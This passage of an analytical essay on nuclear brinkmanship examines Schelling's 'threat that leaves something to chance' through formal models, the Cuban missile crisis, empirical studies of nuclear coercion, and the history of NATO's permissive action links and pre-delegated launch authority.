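In *We haven't got but one more day*, Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) argue that the usual picture of one side threatening the other is oversimplified. In their model of the Cuban missile crisis, both governments decide on each of thirteen days whether to concede. If neither does, nuclear war breaks out that day with a probability that neither controls. The paper sets this probability at 1% on the first day, 20% or more in the middle, and 100% on the last, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect.

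Each leader gains 1 from winning the dispute and loses 1 from losing it. His loss from nuclear war would be between 0 and 10, and the other leader doesn't know the amount. A leader whose loss from war is below 1 will never concede, and a tenth of possible leaders are in this group. Each day has a threshold, found by working backwards from the last day, and a leader concedes if his loss from war would exceed it. As the days pass, the softer leaders concede, and the tougher ones who remain face a higher daily risk. The chance of nuclear war over the whole crisis is nearly 60%.

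This result is frightening, but as Dixit and colleagues say, it is only as good as the guesses behind it. They found similar results when they capped how bad a leader could consider nuclear war at anywhere from 5 to 20 times as bad as losing a diplomatic crisis. Leaders who thought it thousands of times as bad would presumably have conceded much sooner. The model also takes the daily risks as given, so it can't show whether a government could have kept them lower. In Robert Powell's later games, rivals choose how much risk to run.

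### Inputs that nobody can measure

People involved in the crisis gave very different estimates of the risk of war. Ellsberg, who was in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put it between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Dixit and colleagues report that Kennedy put it at 20% on the day the blockade began, and higher later. Ellsberg eventually decided that the higher estimates were right, and that his own had been too low because he had not known how far the leaders were losing control. With the invented figures used earlier, a risk of one in a thousand would have had no effect on the target, and a risk of 20% would have been more than twice what the threatener should accept.

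The historical record does not narrow the range much either. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and no accidental nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since. If the risk had been a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would have been about 93%. At 1% a year, it would still have been about 46%. The record is evidence against a constant risk of 4% a year or more, but it hardly helps distinguish a background risk that a state might tolerate for a generation from one that would probably ruin it within a century.

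The conditional risk is even harder to estimate. Engineers can test a radar and count its false alarms, but nobody can run the same crisis a hundred times. The risk also depends on how each side prepares. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models states whose spending on conventional forces changes the balance of power, how long a war would last, and how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is. In such a model, a government that buys more tanks changes *q* even if it doesn't intend to. Schram finds that accounting for the danger of an accidental exchange may call for larger conventional forces.

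The values are no easier to find. Nobody can observe how many times worse than giving up Berlin a Soviet leader considered nuclear war. The share of targets that would yield is also hard to interpret when the threatener faces only one government. An 80% chance that this government will yield expresses the threatener's confidence, and the people best placed to judge that chance are often the ones who want to make the threat.

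Both the textbook and the invented example also assume that the side making the threat cannot back out after the other side defies it, which no estimate can ensure. In *Brinkmanship*, once the United States has set the risk and the Soviets have defied it, chance alone determines whether war follows. If a president can still refuse to fire, *q* may be much closer to zero than his warnings suggest.

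## Can the risk be real if a leader still has to decide?

A false alarm, a collision or a nervous anti-aircraft crew can kill people without anybody deciding on war, but none of them launches a country's missiles. For an incident to destroy both sides, somebody has to order a nuclear attack and somebody else has to order a reply. Schelling meant his threat to solve the problem that no sensible leader would give such an order. If an accident only returns the leader to the same decision with less time to make it, the threat doesn't solve that problem.

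### Powell's objection

The political scientist Robert Powell made this argument in *The Theoretical Foundations of Strategic Nuclear Deterrence* (1985). He distinguished two ways a state might use nuclear weapons to coerce another. In the risk model, which is Schelling's, nobody fully controls whether a conflict escalates, and each side plays on the other's fear that it will. In the punishment model, leaders stay in control. They can do each other limited damage, perhaps by destroying a single military base, and threaten to do more. The target gives way to avoid further deliberate damage.

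Powell argued that the risk model stops working once both sides have a second-strike capability, and Ellsberg's formula for critical risk helps to show why. In the earlier example, striking first was worth −40 to the Soviets and being struck first −100, which gave a critical risk of 40%. Once American forces are secure, striking first is also worth −100, and the critical risk rises to 100%. A Soviet leader who merely suspects an attack does better to wait. Schelling's example of alerts, in which each side's preparations make the other quicker to fire, depended on an advantage to firing first.

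That leaves accidents and irrational acts. Powell thought the act Schelling's threat relied on was too implausible and concluded that "there is nothing to be left to chance".

On this view, the conditional risk *q* is the chance that defying a threat leads to a serious incident, multiplied by the chance that a leader responds to the incident with nuclear war. If the first is 20% and the second is 5%, *q* is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, which is the threshold in the earlier illustration. If the leader always chooses restraint, *q* is zero however likely an incident is. Powell's objection amounts to saying that the chance of a leader choosing war is zero, or too close to zero to deter anyone.

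It is weaker if the forces are not fully secure. A leader who fears that the next attack will destroy his missiles, or cut him off from them, may again see some advantage in using them early.

### Chance and choice together

Pauly and McDermott, in *International Security* (winter 2022/23), accept that an accident does not start a nuclear war by itself. In Schelling's picture, a climber who slips falls all the way down. Pauly and McDermott add ledges to the cliff, so a climber who slips lands on one, perhaps injured, and has to decide whether to climb back up or go further down. Jumping into the abyss is as irrational from the ledge as it was from the top. But the climber may be angry, frightened or badly informed, and the companion on the rope knows this. Nuclear threats can therefore be credible while leaders keep the power to decide, because nobody can be sure they will decide sensibly.

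Pauly and McDermott disagree with Powell mostly about how unlikely the irrational choice is. Powell treated it as a remote exception, but they think ordinary human psychology makes it a serious possibility. They describe three sources of risk, each of which requires someone to choose badly in a different way.

Governments can make accidents more likely by putting forces on alert, moving them close to the enemy, or letting pilots fly dangerously near the other side's aircraft. Schelling considered such flights the purest real-life example he knew of a threat that leaves something to chance. But even the accidental use of a nuclear weapon would not become a nuclear war unless a leader on the other side responded to it. Pauly and McDermott cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders see their opponents as more united and better controlled than they are. A leader with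 this bias may mistake a blunder for an order from the top and overreact.

They also think leaders overestimate their control over events, and so play down the risk of accidents. This makes accidents more dangerous, but it is a problem for the theory that the risk of accidents gives leverage, because a leader who believes he is in control won't back down out of fear of losing it.

A loss of self-control requires a leader who cannot control his emotions or who acts on a mistaken belief about what the enemy is doing. Kahn expected that a president would see no point in revenge once his anger had cooled. Pauly and McDermott doubt that he would have time to calm down, and they argue that the desire for revenge supports deterrence much more than rational theories allow. They draw on psychological research which finds that anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning,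 while fear makes them more cautious. That research mostly concerns ordinary people facing much smaller stakes. Pauly and McDermott admit that leaders are not typical, but they suspect that politics selects for narcissism and overconfidence, which would make the problem worse.

A leader loses control over others only when somebody else makes the choice. That person might be an officer to whom the leader has delegated authority to fire, as Eisenhower did, or one who disobeys. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force told Sir Arthur Harris to concentrate his bombers on German oil and transport. Harris preferred bombing cities, and the following month he devoted only 6% of his bomb tonnage to oil.

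The decision to escalate may also be the enemy's. A state fighting a limited war may have full control of its own forces, but it can still cross a line that matters more to the opponent than it realised. Kennedy relied on this risk during the Berlin crisis of 1961. He wrote to NATO's commander, General Lauris Norstad, that the Soviets would not believe in the nuclear deterrent unless they saw NATO was ready to fight at a lower level. He also recognised that fighting might provoke an unrestrained Soviet attack.

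Pauly and McDermott give an older example of how such threats can go wrong. In 1757 the French general Montcalm besieged a British garrison of 2,300 at Fort William Henry, in the colony of New York. He warned the defenders that once his cannon opened fire he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. The warriors had come a long way for plunder and felt that the terms denied it to them. They attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. Montcalm's warning was honest, but the danger remained after the British complied. His background risk, *p*, was high as well as his conditional risk, so surrendering did not give the British the safety that was supposed to make it worthwhile.

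### Can a leader set the level of his own anger?

If the danger comes from a leader's emotions, it is unclear how the leader can use it. President Richard Nixon tried to with what he called his madman theory, telling his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969 he sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, where they turned away and circled. He also told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, to shake his head and tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the president was out of control.

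Nixon's performance did not work. A North Vietnamese official later explained that Nixon was withdrawing American troops step by step, so his stick kept getting smaller. Dobrynin took the performance as a sign that Nixon was not a strong leader. Pauly and McDermott conclude that the North Vietnamese saw a man who was in full control and trying to manipulate them.

Being believed might not have helped him much either. As Pauly and McDermott point out, a target that thinks a leader is truly mad has no reason to expect him to stop once it gives in. For the threat to be useful, the target would have to believe that he is unpredictable when defied but will reliably stop once it complies.

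Nixon's failure is only one case, but the problem behind it is general. If a leader can raise and lower his anger at will, his rival has reason to think he can also calm down before launching. If he cannot control his anger, he cannot set the risk at a level he is willing to run.

A leader can partly get around this problem. He can't decide how angry he will be next week, but he can send ships where somebody may attack them, or commit himself so publicly that backing down would humiliate him. Schelling's climber similarly chose how close to the edge to go, but did not choose to feel dizzy there. US Secretary of State James Baker used the public's feelings in this way in 1991, when he told the Iraqi foreign minister that the American people would demand vengeance if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons.

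This gives the leader some influence over the risk but not much idea of its size, since he has to guess how he will behave under a strain he has never experienced. He could even be wrong about the direction. If coming closer to war frightens him more than it angers him, he may become more careful as the crisis gets worse, and the second number in the product will fall while the first rises. Emotion makes the danger of a nuclear crisis more believable, but it does much less to show that anyone can adjust that danger until it is large enough to work and small enough to accept. Pauly and McDermott recommend hotlines, longer procedures for checking orders, and limits on any one person's authority to use nuclear weapons, all of which would reduce the risk they describe.

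### Saturday, 27 October 1962

Both sides of this argument have to explain the Cuban missile crisis. Five days after Kennedy announced the naval blockade, several things went wrong at once.

A Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals had given the order without Moscow's approval when they could not reach their commander. In Washington it looked like a deliberate escalation. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that the United States should bomb the battery responsible if a U-2 was shot down, but Kennedy held the attack back. That evening he sent his brother Robert to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey, and warned that the United States would shoot back if it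 lost more planes. The Soviet defence minister told his officers in Cuba that they had been too hasty and forbade them to fire on American aircraft again. Khrushchev announced on Sunday that he would withdraw the missiles.

Another U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on the same Saturday. Its pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, lost his way on a flight from Alaska to the North Pole to collect dust from Soviet nuclear tests. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him, carrying nuclear-tipped air-to-air missiles, as was standard during an alert. Kennedy had not intended any of it, and remarked that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, suspended such flights. Khrushchev complained in his letter of 28 October that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, and Kennedy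 replied that he regretted the incident and would take precautions.

Local commanders held the most dangerous weapons. Soviet forces in Cuba had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear warheads, which they could have fired at an American landing. Historians disagree about how much discretion Khrushchev had originally given their commander, General Issa Pliyev. Once the crisis began, Moscow told Pliyev not to use them without its permission, and it repeated the ban on 27 October. A Soviet submarine near the blockade line, B-59, also carried a nuclear torpedo. American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make it surface. One officer aboard later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo readied and that his fellow officers, among them Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Other submariners have disputed this account. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about the incident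 at the time, so neither responded to it.

Powell's objection holds up rather well here. In every incident, somebody had a choice and chose restraint. Both leaders then tried to regain control of their forces, the opposite of what one would expect in a competition in risk-taking.

But three escapes are weak evidence that escalation could not have happened. If the people involved had a 20% chance of escalating in each incident, all three would still have ended peacefully about half the time (0.8³, or 51%). Even at 50% each, all three would have ended peacefully about one time in eight. Restraint also seems to have been far from certain. The generals in Cuba did fire, and Kennedy had to overrule a response his advisers had already agreed on.

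Pauly and McDermott take the usual view that Khrushchev gave way because he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the danger. That is true but incomplete, because fear also influenced Kennedy, who secretly gave up the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy's blockade and alerts made dangerous incidents more likely, but he did not plan the ones that probably frightened both men most, such as a pilot straying over Siberia. The Soviet short-range warheads would have made an invasion extremely dangerous, but they gave Khrushchev no leverage because the Americans planning the invasion did not know they were there.

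### Did the First World War get out of control?

The belief that crises can escape leaders' control owes much to July 1914, when, in a familiar account, military timetables dragged Europe's governments into a war that few of them wanted. The historian Marc Trachtenberg attacked this account in a 1990/91 article, which the political scientist Jacques Hymans summarises in his introduction to *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's article. Trachtenberg found remarkably little evidence that events had moved out of control. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, could still act, but after weeks of strain he gave up looking for peace and let events take their course, which Trachtenberg called an "abdication of control".

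In Trachtenberg's view, the theory of inadvertent war depends to an extraordinary degree on this one episode, and Schelling's threat depends in turn on the theory. Trachtenberg also worried that talk of impersonal forces gives politicians an excuse. A leader who expects historians to hold him responsible has a stronger reason to be careful.

Other scholars have contested his reading of 1914. Even if he is right, his argument weakens Schelling's case more than Pauly and McDermott's, because a worn-out leader who stops trying is the kind of human source of risk they describe. Such a leader's rival would have had good reason to fear him. The comparison with a nuclear crisis is limited, though, because Bethmann could think that Germany might win, while a leader facing a second-strike capability has much less excuse for a leap in the dark.

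### Do nuclear threats work?

If nuclear danger produces leverage, one might expect states with nuclear weapons to get their way more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann, the sceptics mentioned at the beginning, tested this in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They examined just over 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. After allowing for other differences between the cases, they found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed. They reasoned that a compellent threat works best when the challenger can seize what it wants or punish the target without much harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons are bad at both.

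Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion the same year, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. He studied twenty crises, all between nuclear-armed states, and counted each state in each opposing pair separately, which gave him 52 observations. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its main aims in 54% of cases and the state with the smaller one in 15%. The pattern remained when he controlled for conventional military strength. He argued that the state with more weapons expects to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it can tolerate more risk in a contest of brinkmanship. In the earlier arithmetic, cutting a state's loss from 99 to 49 raises the risk at which it gives way from 1% to 2%.

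The results are compatible because the studies compare different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with other states and count whether the target met a demand. Kroenig compares larger arsenals with smaller ones, and he also counts it as a victory when a state defended what it had. Nuclear weapons could be poor tools for making demands even if a larger arsenal helped in a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

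Kroenig's evidence is thinner than his 52 observations suggest, because they come from only twenty crises and count the two states in each pair separately, although one state's victory is usually the other's defeat. His explanation also requires leaders to know who has the larger arsenal. According to *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory*, India and Pakistan probably did not know this during their conflicts. The weakness in Sechser and Fuhrmann's evidence is that states choose when to make threats, and a target that would have given in easily may do so before anybody threatens it. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, but no such correction is certain to work.

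Neither study measures chance directly. A target may give way because it fears conventional defeat, a deliberate nuclear attack or an accident, and the outcome looks the same in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann go further and describe a "brinkmanship myth", arguing that leaders in a crisis try to keep control and seldom leave things to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that risk remains even when leaders try to control everything. They may be right, but this makes their theory hard to refute, because both careful and reckless behaviour fit it. Evidence about why particular leaders gave way, like that from Cuba, would test the theory better than more counts of who won.

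In the roundtable, Joshua Rovner of American University raised the possibility that these threats neither give leverage nor cause escalation, which would make them useless but not very dangerous. Pauly and McDermott agreed in principle that such threats could fail for many reasons, but thought the net effect was still unclear.

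## Did locks on NATO's nuclear weapons weaken deterrence?

A government that owns nuclear weapons wants them to work whenever it orders their use and never at any other time. People who design and command nuclear forces call this the always/never problem. Measures that help meet one demand usually make the other harder to meet. If a pilot can arm a bomb alone in a few seconds, it will be ready if war comes, but a pilot who has lost his mind could also use it. Requiring a coded message prevents that, but a loyal pilot cannot use the bomb if the message never arrives.

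A large nuclear force can give up quite a lot of reliability in exchange for safety, provided its bombs fail independently. If each of 1,000 bombs has a 5% chance of failing in use, about 950 will still work, which is more than enough to ruin a country, whereas a single explosion without orders might start a war. But if all the bombs need a code from the same headquarters, and the enemy has a 5% chance of destroying it before it sends the code, there is a 5% chance that none will work.

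A threat can escape a leader's control if weapons might go off without orders. In the early 1960s the United States began putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe to remove much of this danger. If the danger had been making Soviet leaders more careful, they should have become bolder once the locks were in place.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

American law required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons, so allied forces in the 1950s owned the aircraft and launchers while Americans had custody of the bombs and warheads. Custody gave Americans meaningful control while the bombs stayed in a guarded store, but much less once NATO kept some allied aircraft, normally four in a squadron, on quick-reaction alert and already loaded with American bombs.

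Late in 1960 five members of Congress inspected more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their chairman, Chet Holifield, sent President Kennedy a summary of their report in February 1961. His letter (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1961) warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under what he called a "fictional" system of custody. The following year, when the committee questioned General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take command of NATO's forces, Holifield said the Americans had for all practical purposes turned custody of the weapons over to friendly nations (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962).

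Holifield worried most about spies, saboteurs and governments that might fall. Gunmen had just hit French president Charles de Gaulle's car with seven bullets. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who advised the committee, had suggested on the 1960 trip that an electronic device with a master control held by Americans could protect the weapons if somebody seized them or if there was "a Colonel's Revolt".

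The visitors also found that one base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach General Lauris Norstad's headquarters in Paris, so a genuine order to fire might not have arrived.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with the danger of lost communications by pre-delegation, which meant authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces the policy from the mid-1950s, when Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons to defend American territory against air attack. By the end of 1959 he had approved wider instructions for a few senior commanders, including the heads of American forces in Europe and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and missiles. The instructions covered events such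 as a missile attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad.

The instructions mostly did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If tanks from the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany and the American commander could not reach the president, he could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority would have lasted only until he could reach the president. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, a commander in Europe could strike the forces attacking him, but could strike Soviet territory only if the United States was also under attack.

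Eisenhower worked on the wording for years because he feared somebody would assume this authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought extending it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want his senior commanders to pass it down without his specific approval.

These instructions look much like a threat that leaves something to chance. A Soviet invasion would probably have cut the lines to Washington and left the decision to a general who was losing a battle. The danger depended on an attack, so it added mainly to the conditional risk, *q*, rather than the background risk, *p*. Unlike Schelling's rocking boat, however, this danger was meant to be hidden from the target. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allies who heard of them would try to restrict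 American nuclear use or even expel American forces. When the subject came up in the 1964 election, President Lyndon Johnson denied that any such authority existed, although he had renewed it that March. According to Burr, the first published references to the instructions appeared in the early 1980s. Soviet planners may have guessed that the instructions existed, but Washington was running the risk without trying to use it as a deterrent.

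### What a lock does

The idea of locks came partly from RAND, where Fred Iklé led a 1958 study of the risk of accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) suggested that commanders could control a growing and more scattered stock of weapons with "locking devices requiring coded combinations from responsible military commands". They argued that the United States would also have to replace its exposed command posts and telephone lines with ones that could survive an attack, because a control system that would be destroyed in the first strike would deter nobody. They thanked Schelling among their many advisers, noting that not every adviser would agree with every point.

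Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to allies until there were plans to lock them, according to the National Security Archive. During the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, Kennedy also pressed his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to tighten control over NATO's weapons urgently. On 6 June 1962 he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the United States to installing locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The administration asked Congress for $23.3 million and expected to finish by August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority.

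A permissive action link, or PAL, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The first PALs were crude. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, described an electromechanical lock for most bombs and for the warheads of longer-range missiles. Some bombs would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents.

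Wiesner listed four possible purposes for a lock, in order of difficulty. It could stop a single deranged person, satisfy the law on American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle, or make a stolen weapon useless. He thought existing precautions already dealt with the first, at least in part, and that locks would make the protection "probably decisive". Locks would also discourage unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully achieve the last aim until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself when a thief tried to bypass the lock.

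Even a perfect PAL does only part of what "never" requires. It does not keep a bomb from exploding in a fire or a plane crash, which depends on the design of the explosives and the firing circuits. It does not protect against a president who orders a nuclear attack because of a false alarm, since he would send the codes with the order. It also does not restrain anyone who legitimately holds the code, so its effect depends on who that is. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If the American officer guarding the weapon had it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as it was without the lock.

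### Would locked weapons be ready in time?

Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful where foreign troops might get hold of a weapon, but he was much less happy about locking weapons that only Americans handled. He told the committee that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and he did not want American forces to find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield agreed. His committee had wanted a defence against saboteurs and coups, and thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause needless delay.

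Wiesner had already given what seems to be the best answer to this worry, which is that any system that can carry an order to fire can also carry a code. If troops were going to wait for an order anyway, a lock would add little beyond the work of managing the codes. It matters most for troops who would have fired without one. A general who says that locked weapons will not be ready in time is either making a technical complaint about the codes or asking for local officers to be able to act alone, which the locks were supposed to prevent.

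Locks and pre-delegation could also work together. Kennedy ordered the locks while tacitly keeping Eisenhower's instructions, which gave a few commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. If those commanders also held the codes, they could still act when they could not reach Washington. The locks would stop the colonels below them from acting on their own, which Eisenhower had never wanted but had only an instruction to prevent.

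The locks could have weakened deterrence if the codes were kept in a few exposed headquarters. In the earlier example of Ellsberg's critical risk, the Soviets valued striking first at −40 and being struck first at −100, so they would wait unless they thought an American attack was at least 40% likely. If destroying a few headquarters would disable most of the weapons aimed at them, the value of striking first might rise to −20, and the critical risk would fall to 20%. A badly designed lock could therefore make a nervous Soviet leader more likely to attack. But the American bombers and submarines that would have done most of the damage to the Soviet Union were largely outside the NATO programme, so the effect would have been much smaller than in this example.

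### What the locks took out of the threat

Supporters of locks can reply that unauthorised use is purely a background risk, and that removing it leaves the deliberate threat intact. The first claim is nearly right for peacetime. If the chance of an unauthorised use starting a nuclear war was 0.1% a year, it came to about 3% over thirty years. Locks that removed nine tenths of that risk would have cut the thirty-year figure to about 0.3%. The Soviets would have had no less reason for restraint, because a mad pilot's decision to attack in a quiet year would not have depended on what they were doing in Berlin.

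This is less true in a war. Wiesner's third aim was to prevent unauthorised use in "actual military combat", and combat would presumably follow a Soviet attack. The chance that a surrounded artillery crew would fire without permission was part of what an attacker had to fear, so removing it lowers *q* as well as *p*.

Whether the locks weakened deterrence depends on how believable the deliberate threat was. Suppose that after a Soviet attack there is a 20% chance that the president orders nuclear war and a 10% chance that an officer starts one without authority. The probability of nuclear war, *q*, is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%. Locks that stop every such officer reduce it to 20%, which is still far above the 1% threshold in the earlier illustration, so the Soviets are deterred either way. Now suppose the chance that the president gives the order is only 0.5%. Without locks, *q* is about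 10.5%, nearly all of it from the officers. With locks, it falls to 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so the attack becomes worth making.

The claim that locks leave deterrence intact assumes that the deliberate threat was what deterred an attack, and Schelling's theory starts by doubting this. Someone who thinks no president would have traded New York for Paris should worry more about locks than someone who thinks a president might have. But the second calculation leaves out the other things that can go wrong when two nuclear powers fight, such as misread warnings, panic among leaders and limited strikes that grow. Locks don't affect these risks, and if their combined probability were even a few per cent, the attack would again be a bad idea.

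Wiesner's memorandum contains a partial solution. In an emergency, he wrote, the government could release the codes to the American custodians in the field and return to the old state of readiness. The weapons would then be easy to misuse only during a confrontation, when the danger might help deter a rival. A threat to release the codes would also be easier to believe than a threat to start a nuclear war, because releasing them is a much smaller decision. But a president would have to release the codes before the fighting cut his communications, when the other side might still be undecided or already looking for a way to back down. Locking the weapons again would take time and working telephones.

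### Did anybody behave differently?

The clearest change was in Washington's own conduct. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that by May 1962, when plans for locks were well advanced, Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. Because he trusted the controls, he was willing to put more weapons within reach of a European battlefield. This makes it harder to judge how much deterrence lost, since the locks made each weapon harder to misuse but also allowed more of them.

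Allied governments don't seem to have wanted looser control of nuclear weapons. Italy asked for control over the use of any nuclear weapon on its territory. British prime ministers repeatedly sought a say before the Americans fired, and the National Security Archive has published the understandings they reached with American presidents, from Eisenhower and Macmillan to Nixon and Heath. The United States kept these secret so that other allies would not ask for the same, and kept their terms loose to protect its freedom of action. Both allies wanted to be able to restrain American use of the weapons while keeping American protection. France did doubt that the Americans would fire at all, but it had tested its own bomb in February 1960, more than two years before Kennedy's memorandum, so the locks can't have caused the doubt.

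There is no good evidence that the Soviets changed their behaviour because of the locks. Khrushchev made his threats over Berlin and sent missiles to Cuba while NATO's weapons were mostly unlocked, and Berlin was quieter after 1963, with the lock programme under way. If unlocked weapons had been holding him back, one would expect the reverse. But this is a weak test, because other things had changed too. The fright over Cuba gave both sides a reason for caution, American strategic forces were growing quickly, and East Germany, with Soviet consent, had built the Berlin Wall, which eased the problem that had made Khrushchev press so hard. The Soviets may also not have known about the locks at first, since Holifield assured Lemnitzer in September 1962 that his committee had kept the matter completely secret. American officials later described the locks openly, but that doesn't show how much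 Soviet leaders had feared that a NATO officer would use a nuclear weapon without orders. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that any loss of deterrence was too small to notice.

### The Minuteman codes

A lock on a missile gives no protection if its code is widely known. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the American intercontinental missile kept in underground silos, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' codes to eight zeros and left them that way until 1977. He said its generals cared more about launching quickly than about preventing unauthorised launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

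The public evidence does not settle the matter. Blair was describing procedures he had worked with, and the Air Force had a reputation to protect, but memories of a checklist from thirty years earlier can be wrong. Officials were certainly slower to lock Minuteman missiles than NATO's weapons. In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive Link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision until a feasibility study was ready.

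If Blair was right, the generals solved the always/never problem by keeping the lock but cancelling its effect. That would have added to the background risk without deterring the Soviets any further, because they had no way of knowing the code. It would also be a reason to distrust any account of nuclear control that rests only on what a president ordered, including the account of NATO's locks given here.

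### Schelling on control

Schelling argued against loose control of nuclear forces, although his idea of threats that leave something to chance might suggest he would defend a little of it. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960), a magazine article published the same year as *The Strategy of Conflict*, he called for strategic forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights start flashing. The article discusses several novels about accidental war, and the one he admired was Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, which Kubrick later turned into *Dr. Strangelove*. An American general in the novel tricks his own side into attacking Russia, and Schelling was impressed that anyone could invent so plausible a story.

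His main point in the article was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can set off a decision, so governments should limit the decisions as well as prevent the accidents. He thought the pressure to decide quickly came from the advantage of striking first. Much of what makes an attack look dangerous to the enemy also makes waiting look dangerous. If neither side gains by striking an hour sooner or loses by waiting, a frightened government can look for better evidence. Forces that can survive an attack do not have to be launched quickly, so they protect against false alarms.

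In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy read a paper by Schelling. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's influence, quotes it at length. Schelling thought the Soviets would not believe an early threat of all-out nuclear war, and he saw little point in using nuclear weapons to win a battle around Berlin. He thought the United States should use them, if at all, to raise the Soviet leaders' estimate of the risk, and he was prepared to consider a demonstration strike on Soviet soil. He wanted planning for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining, not of tactical target destruction".

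Such a plan requires very tight control. The Soviets might read one explosion at a chosen place as a warning, but only if no artillery officer a hundred miles away is firing at the same time on his own initiative. The president also has to be able to stop, or the Soviets would gain nothing by giving in.

The same essay finds Schelling's work contradictory, because he looked for ways to make nuclear war less likely in *Strategy and Arms Control*, which he wrote with Morton Halperin at about the same time, but for ways to exploit the fear of it in his books on bargaining. Paul Nitze, a senior official in Kennedy's Pentagon, saw a more practical flaw in the Berlin paper. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans twelve, until one side decided it was better to strike first with everything.

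Locks on nuclear weapons are consistent with Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. He wanted a leader to choose a dangerous step and then be unsure where it would lead. In his example, a climber decides how far down a slope to go. A weapon that a lone officer can fire could start a war at any time, in calm periods as well as in crises, whether or not the leader has chosen to raise the risk.

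There is still a wider tension in Schelling's work. The alerts in *The Strategy of Conflict* are dangerous because each side fears a first strike, and in the 1960 article Schelling advised governments to remove the reason for that fear. He wrote that it was hard to imagine an accident or a false alarm leading to full-scale war without an urgent need to strike first. If governments fully followed this advice, most of the risk that his alerts were supposed to create would disappear, and Powell's later objection would be nearly correct. By the time of the Berlin paper, Schelling was relying more on limited nuclear use, which remains dangerous even when both sides' forces are secure, because neither side can be sure how the other will interpret it or where it will stop.

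The weapons nearest the front were the hardest to fit into this scheme. Holifield's committee wanted to move some of them back, so that officers facing defeat by a stronger conventional force would not fire them on their own initiative. According to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a National Security Archive collection reprinted by OpEdNews, Defense Department officials had hoped to fit PALs to the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear gun that American infantry carried in West Germany, but the locks were too heavy.

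## Do forward garrisons and battlefield nuclear weapons create the risk?

During the Cold War, NATO kept small garrisons and nuclear weapons near the front, and both could have made a Soviet attack dangerous whatever Washington preferred. The garrisons were too small to win, but they would have taken casualties in the first hours, and a wider war might then have been hard to avoid. Officers near the front might have fired their nuclear weapons rather than lose them. Both arrangements still exist. NATO has troops in the Baltic states, and Russia says it has nuclear weapons in Belarus.

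### Soldiers who cannot win

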